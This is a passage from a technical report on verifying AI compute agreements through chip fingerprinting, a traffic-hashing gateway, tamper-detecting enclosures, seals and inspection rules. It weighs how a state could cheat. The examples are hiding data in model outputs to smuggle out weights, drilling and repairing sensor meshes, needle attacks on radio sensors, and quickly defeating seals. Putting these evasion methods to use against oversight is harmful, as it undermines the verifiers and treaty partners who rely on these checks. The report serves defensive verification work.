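*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites this conclusion as applying to a "high-capability adversary". The paper adds that nobody can patch a malicious licensed block, a doping trojan or a substituted die once the chip is in use.

### Telling a genuine chip from a decoy

A decoy may be an ordinary computer with a stolen device key, a broken accelerator that fills a slot, or an older model with a new label. No single check reliably catches all of these decoys and genuine chips that have been altered.

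| Check | What it can show | What it can miss | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of serial numbers, owners and locations | A missing or duplicate chip | False labels, altered circuits | Yes |
| Device key | That the responder holds a registered chip's key | A copied key, a trojan | Yes |
| Key from a PUF on the die | The same, without a key stored permanently | A key read while the chip was running, a trojan | Yes |
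| Imaging against the layout file | Added or replaced circuits | A trojan in the file, or in layers nobody imaged | No |
| Destructive sampling | How common alterations are likely to be in the whole fleet | A small number of altered chips | Only those outside the sample |

A registry is the cheapest of these checks, but it has to start early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists tracking existing chips and their supply chain among the tasks that need substantial advance work. It estimates that introducing chips with stronger security and replacing most of those in use would take two to five years.

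Buyers who distrust their suppliers also need physical checks. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for AI companies to physically inspect components and test them for counterfeiting and tampering.

In destructive sampling, inspectors take apart randomly chosen chips. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online forum discussion, suggests registering every chip in a batch and optionally including some that the organisers have deliberately altered. A sealed record made beforehand would later prove which chips were altered. If the laboratory missed them, its finding that the others were clean would be unreliable.

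No one can verify a chip's identity once it is half-dissolved, so a dishonest laboratory could present a different chip as evidence. Both sides should therefore check the chip's device key together before the analysis starts and watch the chip until it is finished.

#### Fingerprinting GPUs

Tee and Happel's GPU fingerprint could help to identify a chip whose device key has leaked. They tested it on 24 Nvidia H200s, registering eight runs for each chip and random number and keeping two more as tests. The fingerprint was right 98.8% of the time with one test run and every time with two.

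With so few GPUs, Tee and Happel give a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100% for the two-run method's perfect result. An error rate of 1.5% in a fleet of 100,000 would wrongly flag 1,500 chips, more than the 1,000 altered chips that matter in the running example. Repeating the test might clear most of the wrongly flagged chips. The inspecting body would also have to decide how close a match must be, because it would compare each GPU with the record for its serial number rather than pick the best match from 24.

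Registration could take a long time as well. The verifier needs a new random number for every check, and registering each number takes eight runs of 2.9 seconds each. Registering enough numbers for four years would take about 80 minutes per GPU for weekly checks and more than nine days for hourly checks.

Tee and Happel have not tested the method on a large fleet, and the questions about restarts, temperature and simulation also remain open. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that an owner who defeated the known ones could still be caught. But the verifier would have to run the secret programs on every chip before sale without letting the owner learn them. Even a reliable fingerprint would show only that a chip is the same one that was registered. It would not reveal a trojan present at registration, and might not reveal a later change to a circuit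 the program does not use.

### Checking without a jointly trusted processor

Two governments may never agree that a particular chip is free of trojans. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that doesn't require both to trust the same processor. It sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and records fingerprints (hashes) of the traffic. Inspectors can later demand the data behind a hash, and a separate facility checks whether that data matches the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

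The gateway works roughly as follows:

1. One processor overwrites the parts of each message's header that could hide a signal, and sends messages on a fixed schedule.
2. Some headers need random numbers. The owner's device commits to a number a and the verifier's device to a number b. They then reveal both, and the gateway uses a XOR b. Neither side can control the result.
3. Another processor calculates the hashes and sends them to the verifier through an optical fibre.
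4. A passive splitter sends part of the light to the owner, who can check that nothing except the correct hashes is leaving.
5. A device controlled by the owner evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the timing carries a hidden message. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this device did not change them.

The splitters divide light without computing anything, so they have no logic that could hide a trojan. The processors may still contain trojans, but each side can compare their output with the output it expects.

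The gateway's main weakness is that the state could hide data in the answers its AI models give to customers. Small rounding differences make those answers hard to reproduce exactly, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

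enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 100,000 accelerators in the running example would take less than five. This is a worst case, with every GPU answering customers at full speed. Making the models' calculations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap.

Cankaya and colleagues have not tested the gateway in hardware. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. However, other researchers have built traffic filters that run at that speed.

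The design does not restrict the content of incoming messages, so it would not stop a command meant for a hidden off-switch in the accelerators. It also depends on someone guarding the building against other ways of getting data out, such as radio or power-line signals. It does not detect undeclared computers either. If the state moved 1,000 accelerators to a secret site, the gateway would still report correctly on the traffic of the remaining 99,000.

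## Choosing an enclosure that detects intrusion

Most of the physical attacks described so far require the owner to touch the hardware. A secure enclosure is a housing around chips or servers that detects intrusion and may respond to it, so the owner has to defeat the housing before trying any of these attacks. An enclosure does not stop the owner from exploiting a firmware flaw over the network.

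### How the sensors work

The most established sensor is a conductive mesh, a flexible sheet of long zigzagging wires wrapped around a circuit board. A circuit inside the mesh constantly measures the wires' resistance. If a drill breaks a wire or shorts two together, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes the wire mesh around the IBM 4765, a plug-in card that protects cryptographic keys. The wires run on four layers under an opaque resin and are at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. The layout varies between cards, so an attacker can't use a map of one card's mesh to get through another's.

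This kind of mesh needs power at all times, including in storage. The factory arms the sensor, and a battery keeps it running. If the battery runs down, the card loses its keys. Heat or vibration during shipping can cause a false alarm, so the cards usually travel in insulated boxes with gel packs.

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery, because its own electrical pattern yields the key. It contains a grid of fine wires on two layers. The capacitance between crossing wires, meaning how much charge they hold at a given voltage, varies slightly with manufacturing. When the device starts, a circuit under the cover does the following:

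1. It checks that no wire is broken or shorted.
2. It measures the capacitances and derives a key from the differences between them.
3. It uses the key to decrypt the device's sensitive data.
4. It keeps watching for changes while the device runs.

The cover is therefore both a PUF and a physical barrier. A hole made while the power is off changes the capacitances, so the circuit derives the wrong key at the next start.

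Radio waves can protect a whole server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, placed two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits at frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz, and the other records the signal after it has bounced off the walls and components. A needle or a moved cable changes the echoes. At each frequency, the system calculates

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²),

where a is the signal strength now and b is the strength recorded when the case was known to be intact. The result is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. The system averages d over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

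An authorised technician can open a radio-protected case, close it and record a new reference, which is not possible with a mesh. The radio sensor still needs a battery, because an owner could otherwise tamper with it while the power is off.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) adds a panel of 64 small reflectors, and switching any of them between its two settings changes the echoes. An attacker might build a replica of the server, work out how a needle affects the echoes, and transmit a signal to cancel the effect. Keeping the panel's settings secret helps against this because the attacker does not know which signal to send.

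### What the drill and needle tests found

| Sensor | Intrusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PUF cover | 0.3 mm hole | Detected; about 80 bits of the key lost |
| PUF cover | 5 mm hole, wires repaired | Detected; 62 bits lost |
| PUF cover | 0.3 mm hole, wires repaired | Detected; about 28 bits lost |
| Radio in a running server | 1 mm needle, 40 mm deep | Detected at 114 to 116 of 117 positions |
| The same, with radio chips costing under $5 | 1 mm needle, 40 mm deep | Detected at 90 to 108 of 117 positions |
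| Radio in a desktop computer with a fan running, panel set at random | 0.3 mm needle, 20 mm deep | Detected in 23% of tests |
| The same, with the panel tuned to ignore the fan | 0.3 mm needle, 20 mm deep | Detected at 77% of 250 positions |

The radio results are for thresholds at which no normal reading caused an alarm.

#### The PUF cover

Immler and colleagues made 115 covers and drilled several of them. They had to switch off the check for broken wires for these tests because it would have detected the holes immediately. The key bits lost to drilling are a second line of defence, since an attacker who repaired the wires and read the rest of the key would still have to guess the missing bits.

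That defence is weak against an owner with a large fleet. If each of the 100,000 accelerators in the running example could try a billion keys a second, trying every value of 80 missing bits would take about 380 years, but 62 bits would take 13 hours and 28 bits almost no time. A separate measurement of the capacitances still detected both repaired holes, so the attacker would also have to disable the alarm in the circuit under the cover.

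A real attacker would find the 5 mm hole harder to repair than the team did, because the team reconnected the inner wires before mounting the cover. However, a state with many spare covers could try patching a hole with a piece cut from another cover, which the team lacked the equipment to do.

Between −20°C and 60°C, the cover's measurements drifted little enough for the circuit to correct them. The team tested only three covers this way and did not run a fleet of finished devices, so the experiment gives no yearly false-alarm rate.

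#### The radio sensor

Staat and colleagues ran their server for ten days while its workload and temperature varied, and saw no false alarms. They chose the alarm threshold from the same data, so this result is weak evidence about long-term use. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of enclosures would raise a false alarm in a year, a maker would have to run about 300 of them for a year without a false alarm.

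The sensor also had blind spots. The needle could enter the server through 170 holes, but the team limited the ten-day test to 117 in the area the antennas covered well. Radio sensing is weak close to the walls, and the main board sat near the bottom of the case, so an attacker could probably reach its underside unnoticed. More antennas or a different layout might fix this. The team did not test a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the echoes less than a metal needle.

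Researchers have exploited blind spots in commercial products. Staat and colleagues cite an attack that used needles to get past the tamper sensors of two PIN-entry devices for card payments.

The fan in the desktop computer created a trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. With the panel set at random and the threshold chosen while the fan was off, 83% of normal readings caused alarms once the fan was on. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the sensor then missed 77% of the needles. Tuning the panel reduced false alarms to 2.4% of readings at the original threshold.

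Even a 2.4% false-alarm rate is far too high for continuous monitoring. At one reading a second, it would cause a false alarm about every 42 seconds. To keep the chance of a false alarm to 1% a year, only about one reading in three billion could trigger one. A practical system would therefore have to wait for several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm, which would also give an attacker more time.

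The tuned system used a radio band only 20 MHz wide. In a separate test with a 7 GHz band, the sensor detected all 250 needles, but transmitting over such a wide band may conflict with radio regulations. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues found that secret panel settings could keep the share of needles missed because of the cancelling signal below 10% at the best frequencies.

### What is already sold and certified

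FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. It has four levels of physical security:

| Level | Physical protection, in outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence |
| 3 | A strong housing, and opening its covers erases the secrets |
| 4 | Sensors detect penetration from any direction and erase the secrets; the device also protects itself against abnormal temperature and voltage |

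Devices one level apart can differ greatly. According to Staat and colleagues, Amazon's key-management module has level 3 physical security, with a hard metal case and a switch that erases the keys when triggered. The IBM 4767, the successor to the 4765, reached level 4 with a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. Both devices were certified under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, so a buyer should check which version a current certificate covers.

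Devices at the same level can also differ. Immler and colleagues examined an HP module whose mesh had wires 1 mm wide, much coarser than IBM's, and a layout that could not vary between devices. HP had certificates for it at both levels 3 and 4. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its keys if the temperature left a set range.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. Petrie and Aarne still thought that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but found it hard to estimate the cost of defeating each device. A certificate does not provide that estimate, because it records only that a device passed the tests for its level.

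These products also have an easier task than a governed chip's enclosure. They only need to keep keys secret, so erasing the keys is enough, but an accelerator may still be able to compute after its keys are erased.

### Enclosures proposed for AI hardware

The flexHEG enclosure's design is still undecided. It could surround one accelerator, a server or a whole rack, together with the processor that checks how the accelerators are used. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they want a version that can be deployed within one to three years. They say an enclosure that could stop a state from openly attacking its chips might be a separate project. Governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

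TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, makes a stronger claim. In a recruitment post on the online forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" and stops attackers from disabling governance mechanisms. The company was hiring engineers to design and prototype hardware, which suggests the product was at an early stage. No independent test appears to be public. A buyer should ask for drilling tests with and without repairs, and for a measured false-alarm rate.

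The secure weight module is a proposed tamper-resistant device that would protect a trained model's weights from theft or misuse. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it eighth in importance among priorities for AI security. It remains a goal for research and development. An AI company protecting its own model would have good reason to guard the module and keep it working, whereas the owner of a governed chip may be the one attacking the chip.

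### Heat, cables and repairs

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that adapting existing enclosures to AI hardware may take substantial work, partly because the enclosure must let heat out without weakening its boundary. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

One option is to put the sensing layer between the chip and its cooler. The temperature then rises across the layer by

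ΔT = qd / k,

where q is the heat flow per unit of area, d is the layer's thickness and k is its thermal conductivity. If 1,200 watts pass through 16 square centimetres, q is 750,000 watts per square metre. A plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a typical k of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would make the chip about 375°C hotter. To limit the rise to 5°C, the film would have to conduct heat 75 times better. An ordinary plastic mesh therefore won't work there, though a thin ceramic layer might.

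The other option is to enclose the cooler too. In an air-cooled server, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. In a liquid-cooled server, the pipes could pass through the wall, or the liquid could stay in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. Liquid cooling should make radio sensing easier if it removes most of the fans, but both radio experiments used machines with fans.

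Cables give the owner another way to attack the chip. Power lines can carry glitches in and side-channel signals out, so they need filters and voltage sensors. Data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, this includes data on the fast links between accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these links would use about 3% of an H100's computing power. Enclosing eight accelerators together keeps the links between them inside.

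Larger enclosures make repairs a bigger problem. If 1% of accelerators fail each year, about 7.7% of enclosures with eight accelerators will have at least one failure a year. In the running example, that is nearly 970 of the 12,500 enclosures. Fans, pumps and memory will cause more failures. Every repair gives the owner an excuse to open an enclosure, so repairs would have to be done with an inspector present or at a trusted facility.

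The designer could instead seal the enclosure permanently and include a spare accelerator. At the same failure rate, 27% of sealed enclosures with eight accelerators would lose at least one within four years. With a ninth, only about 5% would have fewer than eight working by then. But the spare increases the number of accelerators by 12.5%. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that owners would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with strong high-level support.

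### What should happen after an alarm

| Response | Effect | Recovery from a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Inspectors learn of the alarm | Inspect the enclosure | The chip keeps working until someone acts |
| Erase keys | The chip can no longer prove its identity or decrypt protected data | Inspect it and install new keys | The chip may still compute |
| Blow fuses | Permanent changes inside the chip stop it from working | Replace the accelerators | The maker must build the fuses into the chip |
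| Destroy the chip | A voltage surge or intense heat damages the circuits | Replace the accelerators | The enclosure must store enough energy and release it in time |

The owner controls the cables and can block a report of an intrusion. Each enclosure should therefore regularly send a signed message that it has detected no intrusion, and inspectors should treat a missing message as an alarm.

If a chip's firmware is encrypted, erasing the keys that decrypt it can also stop the chip from computing. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a capable attacker would need to obtain the decrypted firmware only once, perhaps from an employee of the maker, to run it on every device.

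The proposed ways to disable a chip permanently differ in how soon they could be ready. Capacitors that send a damaging surge into the chip could be added to existing accelerators. Antifuses, switches that start open and close permanently, would require a new chip design with thousands or millions of them spread throughout it. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a material on the chip's surface that would burn very hot when ignited.

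An attacker can prevent any of these responses by disconnecting the response circuit before it activates. Deriving a key from a PUF can take seconds, and Staat and colleagues' laboratory radio took a quarter of a second per reading, which might give an attacker enough time. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest pairing a PUF with sensors that react within milliseconds, and using several sensors that can each trigger the response independently.

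In the running example, reporting the alarm and erasing the keys should be enough, as long as inspectors promptly examine every enclosure that stops answering. The open variant needs a permanent response.

### False alarms across the fleet

The 100,000 accelerators in the running example fill 12,500 enclosures, with eight in each. Nobody has measured a yearly false-alarm rate for such an enclosure, so the table shows three possible rates.

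| Yearly false-alarm rate per enclosure | False alarms a year | Sound accelerators disabled if the response is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 100 |
| 1% | 125 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 10,000 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a permanent response would disable 1,000 working accelerators a year. Replacing them would cost $30 million, assuming $30,000 each. If the response only erased keys, the inspecting body would have to examine two or three enclosures a week and install new keys.

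Smaller enclosures would not reduce the losses unless they also had a lower false-alarm rate. With one accelerator per enclosure and the same 1% rate, 1,000 false alarms a year would each disable one accelerator.

False alarms can also hide real tampering. The state needs to alter 1,000 accelerators, which fill 125 enclosures, and a 1% false-alarm rate produces 125 false alarms a year. If inspectors routinely accepted the owner's word that an alarm was false, the state could attack 125 enclosures in a year without the number of alarms looking very unusual. The inspecting body therefore has to examine each enclosure that triggers an alarm before the owner repairs or discards it.

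The table gives averages, but alarms may come in clusters. A cooling failure, whether accidental or caused by a saboteur, could push thousands of enclosures past their temperature limits at once. If 10% of the enclosures responded, a permanent response would disable 10,000 accelerators. If the response erased the keys instead, inspectors would have to examine 1,250 enclosures, and the state could use the confusion to tamper with some of them.

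A designer can reduce these risks by using two kinds of sensor and making the permanent response harder to trigger than the reversible one. Suppose a mesh and a radio sensor each detect 90% of intrusions, and their failures are independent. If either sensor can trigger key erasure, the enclosure will erase the keys in 99% of intrusions. If it destroys the chips only when both sensors detect an intrusion, it will do so in only 81% of intrusions, but a fault in one sensor alone will not ruin eight accelerators.

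## Choosing seals and learning from arms control

An enclosure's sensors need power, and somebody still has to open the enclosure for repairs. A tamper-indicating seal is a simpler way to check whether anyone has opened a door, crate or server since the last inspection. It is a device or material that changes visibly or electronically when the seal is opened, and most kinds need no power.

A seal records an opening but does not prevent it. An attacker with cutters can remove almost any seal, but the next inspector will find it broken or missing. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) therefore defines "defeating" a seal as removing it and resealing, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected.

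Every seal needs a unique identity, or the owner could break it and replace it with another of the same model. A tag provides only the identity. The main attacks on a tag are counterfeiting and "lifting", which means moving it to another object without anyone noticing. The owner might lift a tag from an accelerator and stick it on a decoy.

### Seals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals containers, rooms and equipment at nuclear sites so that inspectors can tell later whether anyone has opened them.

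| Type | How it works | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | The ends of a wire loop meet inside a small copper and brass capsule with unique marks on its inner surfaces | Examines the wire, cuts it and takes the seal to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with a record |
| Fibre-optic loop | Closing the seal cuts some of the fibre-optic cable's many cores at random, which gives the seal a unique light pattern | Compares the pattern on site with the one recorded at closing |
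| Electronic | A powered device monitors a loop and records each opening | Reads the record |
| Surface-pattern tag | Particles, scratches or natural texture form a pattern that is hard to copy | Compares it with an earlier image |

A surface-pattern tag shows an opening only if it lies across a joint and breaks when the joint opens.

The IAEA has used the metal cap seal since the 1960s. Its 2022 article *Small device big effect* reported that the agency verified more than 17,000 passive (unpowered) seals in 2021. Elsewhere, the IAEA gives a figure of 27,900 seals for the same year, which may include other kinds.

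The metal seal's main drawback is that inspectors get the result only after the seal has reached Vienna. The IAEA has developed a replacement, the field verifiable passive seal, which inspectors check on site with a reader that compares it with reference photographs. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal, where and when. The IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal seals. In *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, White, Parada and colleagues (2024) still described the metal seal as the agency's most common loop seal.

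White and colleagues at Sandia, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, built a seal that turns black when air gets in. Its clear plastic body contains coloured beads soaked in a chemical that reacts with oxygen, and the random arrangement of the beads identifies the seal. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour before use and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. Drilling into a seal turned it black within two hours. But after three or four months at room temperature, some seals darkened by themselves enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. Higher temperatures sped this up, which would be a problem behind a rack of hot servers.

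### What the Los Alamos team found

Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne National Laboratory, spent years looking for ways to defeat seals. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) covered 94 designs, all of which the team defeated. They included 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables, 13 plastic seals and three electronic seals. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) gave results for 244 designs, 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards.

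| | 94 designs (1996) | 244 designs (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat one seal | 4.3 minutes on average, from 3 seconds to 125 minutes | 1.4 minutes on average, median 43 seconds |
| Cost of the first attack | $56 on average, from $0.15 to $750 | $78 on average, median $5 |
| Cost of repeating it | Lower, but not stated | 62 cents on average, median 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | Not stated | 2.3 hours on average, median 12 minutes |

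In the 1996 study, each additional dollar in a seal's price added less than one second to the time needed to defeat it. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that high-tech electronic seals are often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones. By then the team had defeated at least 20 seals in use for nuclear applications.

These averages mix cheap plastic seals with specialised ones, so they don't show how long any particular safeguards seal would last. The 1996 times are also for someone who had practised the attack. Johnston acknowledged that sponsors rarely pay for rigorous tests of an attack, though he thought this mattered less when the attack was quick and cheap. But the 1996 attacks used only tools that one person could carry, and a state could do much more.

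People were often a bigger weakness than the seals. Johnston and Warner described a 2006 test in which 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing at spotting product packaging that a student had tampered with by simple methods. This suggests that general expertise is not enough, though a test on packaging does not give a detection rate for safeguards seals.

Johnston and Warner reported that most attacks on seals have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, but these require installers and inspectors who understand how each seal can fail, look for the likely attacks and have hands-on training. The team calls everything that happens to a seal, from purchase and storage to inspection and disposal, its "use protocol", and considers a seal no better than that protocol. For example, careful inspection does little good if the state can take blank seals from an unlocked cupboard.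 None of these papers measures how much training improves detection, so an inspecting body should test its own staff with seals that a separate team has secretly attacked.

### Responses and better designs

No seal maker appears to have published a detailed reply to these findings. Johnston wrote that when people were told seals can be defeated, they often responded with "vehement denial" or concluded, just as unhelpfully, that seals are useless.

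The IAEA has responded publicly by developing a better seal, though it has not presented this as an answer to Los Alamos. It published about 40 requirements for a new seal in 2020. *The Process of Developing a New Passive Seal for Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by agency staff, emphasised the advantage of faster checks in the field. An independent attempt to defeat the finished seal would be more informative, but none seems to be public.

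Johnston and colleagues proposed a different approach, the "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with a secret that proves nobody has opened the seal and erases it when somebody does. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to repair the damage or make a counterfeit.

Their Time Trap, a prototype made from less than $8 of parts, works as follows:

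1. Inspectors load a secret from which the seal can calculate a different code for every minute.
2. When the seal detects an opening, it displays the time and that minute's code, and erases what it needs to calculate later codes.
3. The inspector who opens the container reports the time and code to headquarters.
4. Headquarters checks that the time matches the inspector's visit and that the code is right for that time.

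If the state has already opened the container, the seal shows the earlier time, and a counterfeit seal can't produce the right code for the later one. The code also proves that the inspector checked the seal, as long as headquarters has not told the inspector what to expect.

Against a state, however, the Time Trap is only as secure as its small processor. The state could try to read the secret with a laser or a glitch before the seal detects the attack, or get in by a route the seal's sensors miss. Johnston and Warner also listed battery life, false alarms and handling the secrets as unsolved problems.

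### Equipment that both sides must trust

Johnston and colleagues point out that treaty monitoring differs from most security work because the potential cheater, not the defender, owns the building, and inspectors are absent most of the time. Sometimes the host's staff install or remove the seals while inspectors watch, and could leave a seal partly open or swap it by sleight of hand.

The host may fear that an inspector's camera, electronic seal or network monitor might secretly record model weights or military work. The inspector fears that the host will alter the same device so that it reports nothing wrong. A host that examines the device alone can tamper with it. If the inspector keeps the device locked away, the host can't rule out a hidden transmitter.

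#### Choosing at random from duplicates

One remedy is for the inspectors to bring several identical devices and let the host choose. Suppose they bring ten, and the host picks one at random to install and five to take apart. If the inspectors have planted a transmitter in one device, there is a 10% chance that the host installs it and a 50% chance that it goes to the host's laboratory. Planting two transmitters would not help. The chance that the host installs one and misses the other falls to

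2/10 × 4/9 ≈ 9%.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory recognises every transmitter it receives. If the laboratory can't recognise an alteration, such as a doping trojan, the inspectors can put that alteration in all ten devices and be sure of success. Random selection also doesn't protect against a flaw in the shared design.

The host can instead supply the devices and let the inspectors choose one, but the chosen device then stays in the host's building, where the host can alter it.

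#### Sealed storage

Both sides can put the chosen devices and some spares in a locked container and each add a seal, so that neither can open it without defeating the other's. Simple passive seals are useful here because they have no electronics in which to hide a microphone, and the host can cut duplicates open to check.

Sealed storage still depends on the seals, and a state may have months to practise defeating copies of them. If a seal looks damaged, the safest response is to discard everything in the container, but a host could then delay an inspection by damaging a seal. Keeping spare devices in a second place would limit the delay.

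#### Joint examination

The two sides can also take a device apart together, so that neither can alter it during the examination. This works well for simple parts. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, gives the example of an optical splitter, in which two glass fibres touch. Both sides can examine it under a microscope. If an examination would destroy the part, Cankaya suggests making it easy to replace, so that either side can demand a laboratory examination at short notice.

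Arms-control researchers have built "information barriers", which measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no. Cankaya concludes from three decades of this work that researchers have not managed to build electronics that both sides trust, except for extremely simple chips.

Joint examination is hardest after a device has been used. A monitor that has processed model weights may still contain some of them, so the host will not want it to leave the building. The inspectors may therefore have to examine it there or let the host destroy it. Erasing the memory would ease the host's concern but could erase evidence of tampering.

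Cankaya proposes letting each side rely only on its own processors. The host, the inspectors and a third party would each have a small group of computers that they trust inside the data centre. The three groups would examine the same confidential records and release a result only if they all agreed. A dishonest computer could still send one bit of information by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties would have to limit the number of faults they tolerated. Like the gateway described earlier, this design replaces a shared trusted chip with comparisons between chips that not every party trusts, and it still needs to be tested in practice.

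### What to seal in a data centre

Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, argued that no single seal is best, because the right choice depends on the adversary, the staff, the container and the consequences of failure. In a data centre, the designer can start by considering the attacks that require physical access.

| What to seal | What the seal could reveal | Suitable type |
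|---|---|---|
| Emergency exits and rarely used loading doors | Removal of accelerators | Wire or fibre-optic loop |
| Rack doors | Access to any server in the rack | Fibre-optic loop |
| Server lids | A memory interposer, a glitching implant or a swapped accelerator | Surface-pattern tag across the joint |
| Unused network, USB and management ports | A hidden connection or an attack through recovery mode | Plug with a surface-pattern tag |
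| Inspectors' cameras, network monitors and their cables | An attempt to blind or bypass them | Fibre-optic loop or sealed cable duct |
| Spare accelerators, boards and memory | Parts altered before installation | Sealed crate with a list of device keys or serial numbers |
| Failed accelerators awaiting destruction | Parts taken for laboratory practice | The same |

A seal on a rack door is useless if the owner can unscrew the side panel, so inspectors also have to check hinges, screws and walls. If they use adhesive labels, they should compare each label with a photograph taken when they applied it, because a replacement may look convincing by itself.

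In the running example, 100,000 accelerators fill 12,500 servers. Putting two seals on each server would take 25,000 seals, close to the larger of the IAEA's two worldwide figures for 2021. If each rack holds four servers, sealing two doors on each of the 3,125 racks instead would take only 6,250 seals, but opening a rack for a repair would then expose 32 accelerators rather than eight.

Seals would not slow the state much by themselves. To reach the 125 servers that hold 1,000 accelerators, it would have to open 32 racks. At the median of 43 seconds per seal, defeating one seal on each rack would take 23 minutes. Even seals that took 100 times longer to defeat would add only about 38 hours of work. A buyer should therefore judge a seal mainly by how reliably a trained inspector can tell that somebody has defeated it.

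Seals and designs also need to be replaced regularly. White and colleagues explain that leaving a seal in place for years gives an adversary more time to plan an attack, and keeping a design in use gives them more time to exploit any weakness in it. The inspecting body could keep two or three designs in use and change them without notice.

### Who may break a seal for repair

Repairs would give the state frequent opportunities to tamper. At the 1% failure rate assumed for enclosures, technicians would open about 19 servers a week. If nobody examined the servers afterwards, the state could alter the accelerators in 125 of them within seven weeks.

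Waiting for an inspector before every repair would leave servers idle. The IAEA has faced a similar problem with facilities that handle sealed containers every day. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, a Sandia paper about a planned Swedish store for spent nuclear fuel, notes that the agency lets operators either apply seals or remove them, but not both. A data centre could use the same rule:

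1. The state's technician reports the fault and photographs the seal.
2. The technician breaks it in view of a camera and keeps every piece for the inspectors.
3. Any replacement comes from a sealed crate, and the failed part goes into another.
4. The server may return to work, but the inspecting body counts it as unverified.
5. An inspector compares the inside of the server with earlier photographs, checks the accelerators' device keys and applies a new seal.

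The agreement should limit the number of unverified servers. With 19 repairs a week and weekly visits by inspectors, up to about 19 servers, or 152 accelerators, would be awaiting verification at once. A limit of 50 servers would allow for a week with more repairs than usual and stay well below the 125 that matter. Inspectors can't see a change inside a chip, so some of the replaced and repaired accelerators should also go to a laboratory.

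Inspectors can also cheat. In 2005, Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its staff. Whatever the agency does now, a state would have a strong reason to recruit the inspector who reseals its servers. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Two inspectors from different countries could check each repaired server, and headquarters could compare their photographs.

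### Cameras and logs

A camera can record someone defeating a seal even if the seal shows no sign of it. The IAEA approved a dual containment and surveillance system for a dry storage facility in Brazil, according to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An attacker must defeat both measures in a dual system to avoid detection. A camera watching a sealed rack provides this protection only if no single attack, such as cutting the power, can defeat both the camera and the seal. Inspectors must also protect the camera, as the IAEA does by putting seals on its surveillance equipment.

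Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters and leaves the data centre, which devices they touch, the building's perimeter and the cables of the inspectors' monitors. Any seals would get occasional random checks. This division is sensible because a seal keeps its evidence until the next visit, whereas nobody can reconstruct an unrecorded entry.

The host will worry about what the cameras record. They can face rack doors and corridors rather than screens, and the recordings can stay on site in a store that both sides have sealed. If a seal or log looked wrong, inspectors would ask for footage from specific times. The store would also need regular signed messages confirming that the cameras are working, or the host could delete incriminating footage and blame a fault.

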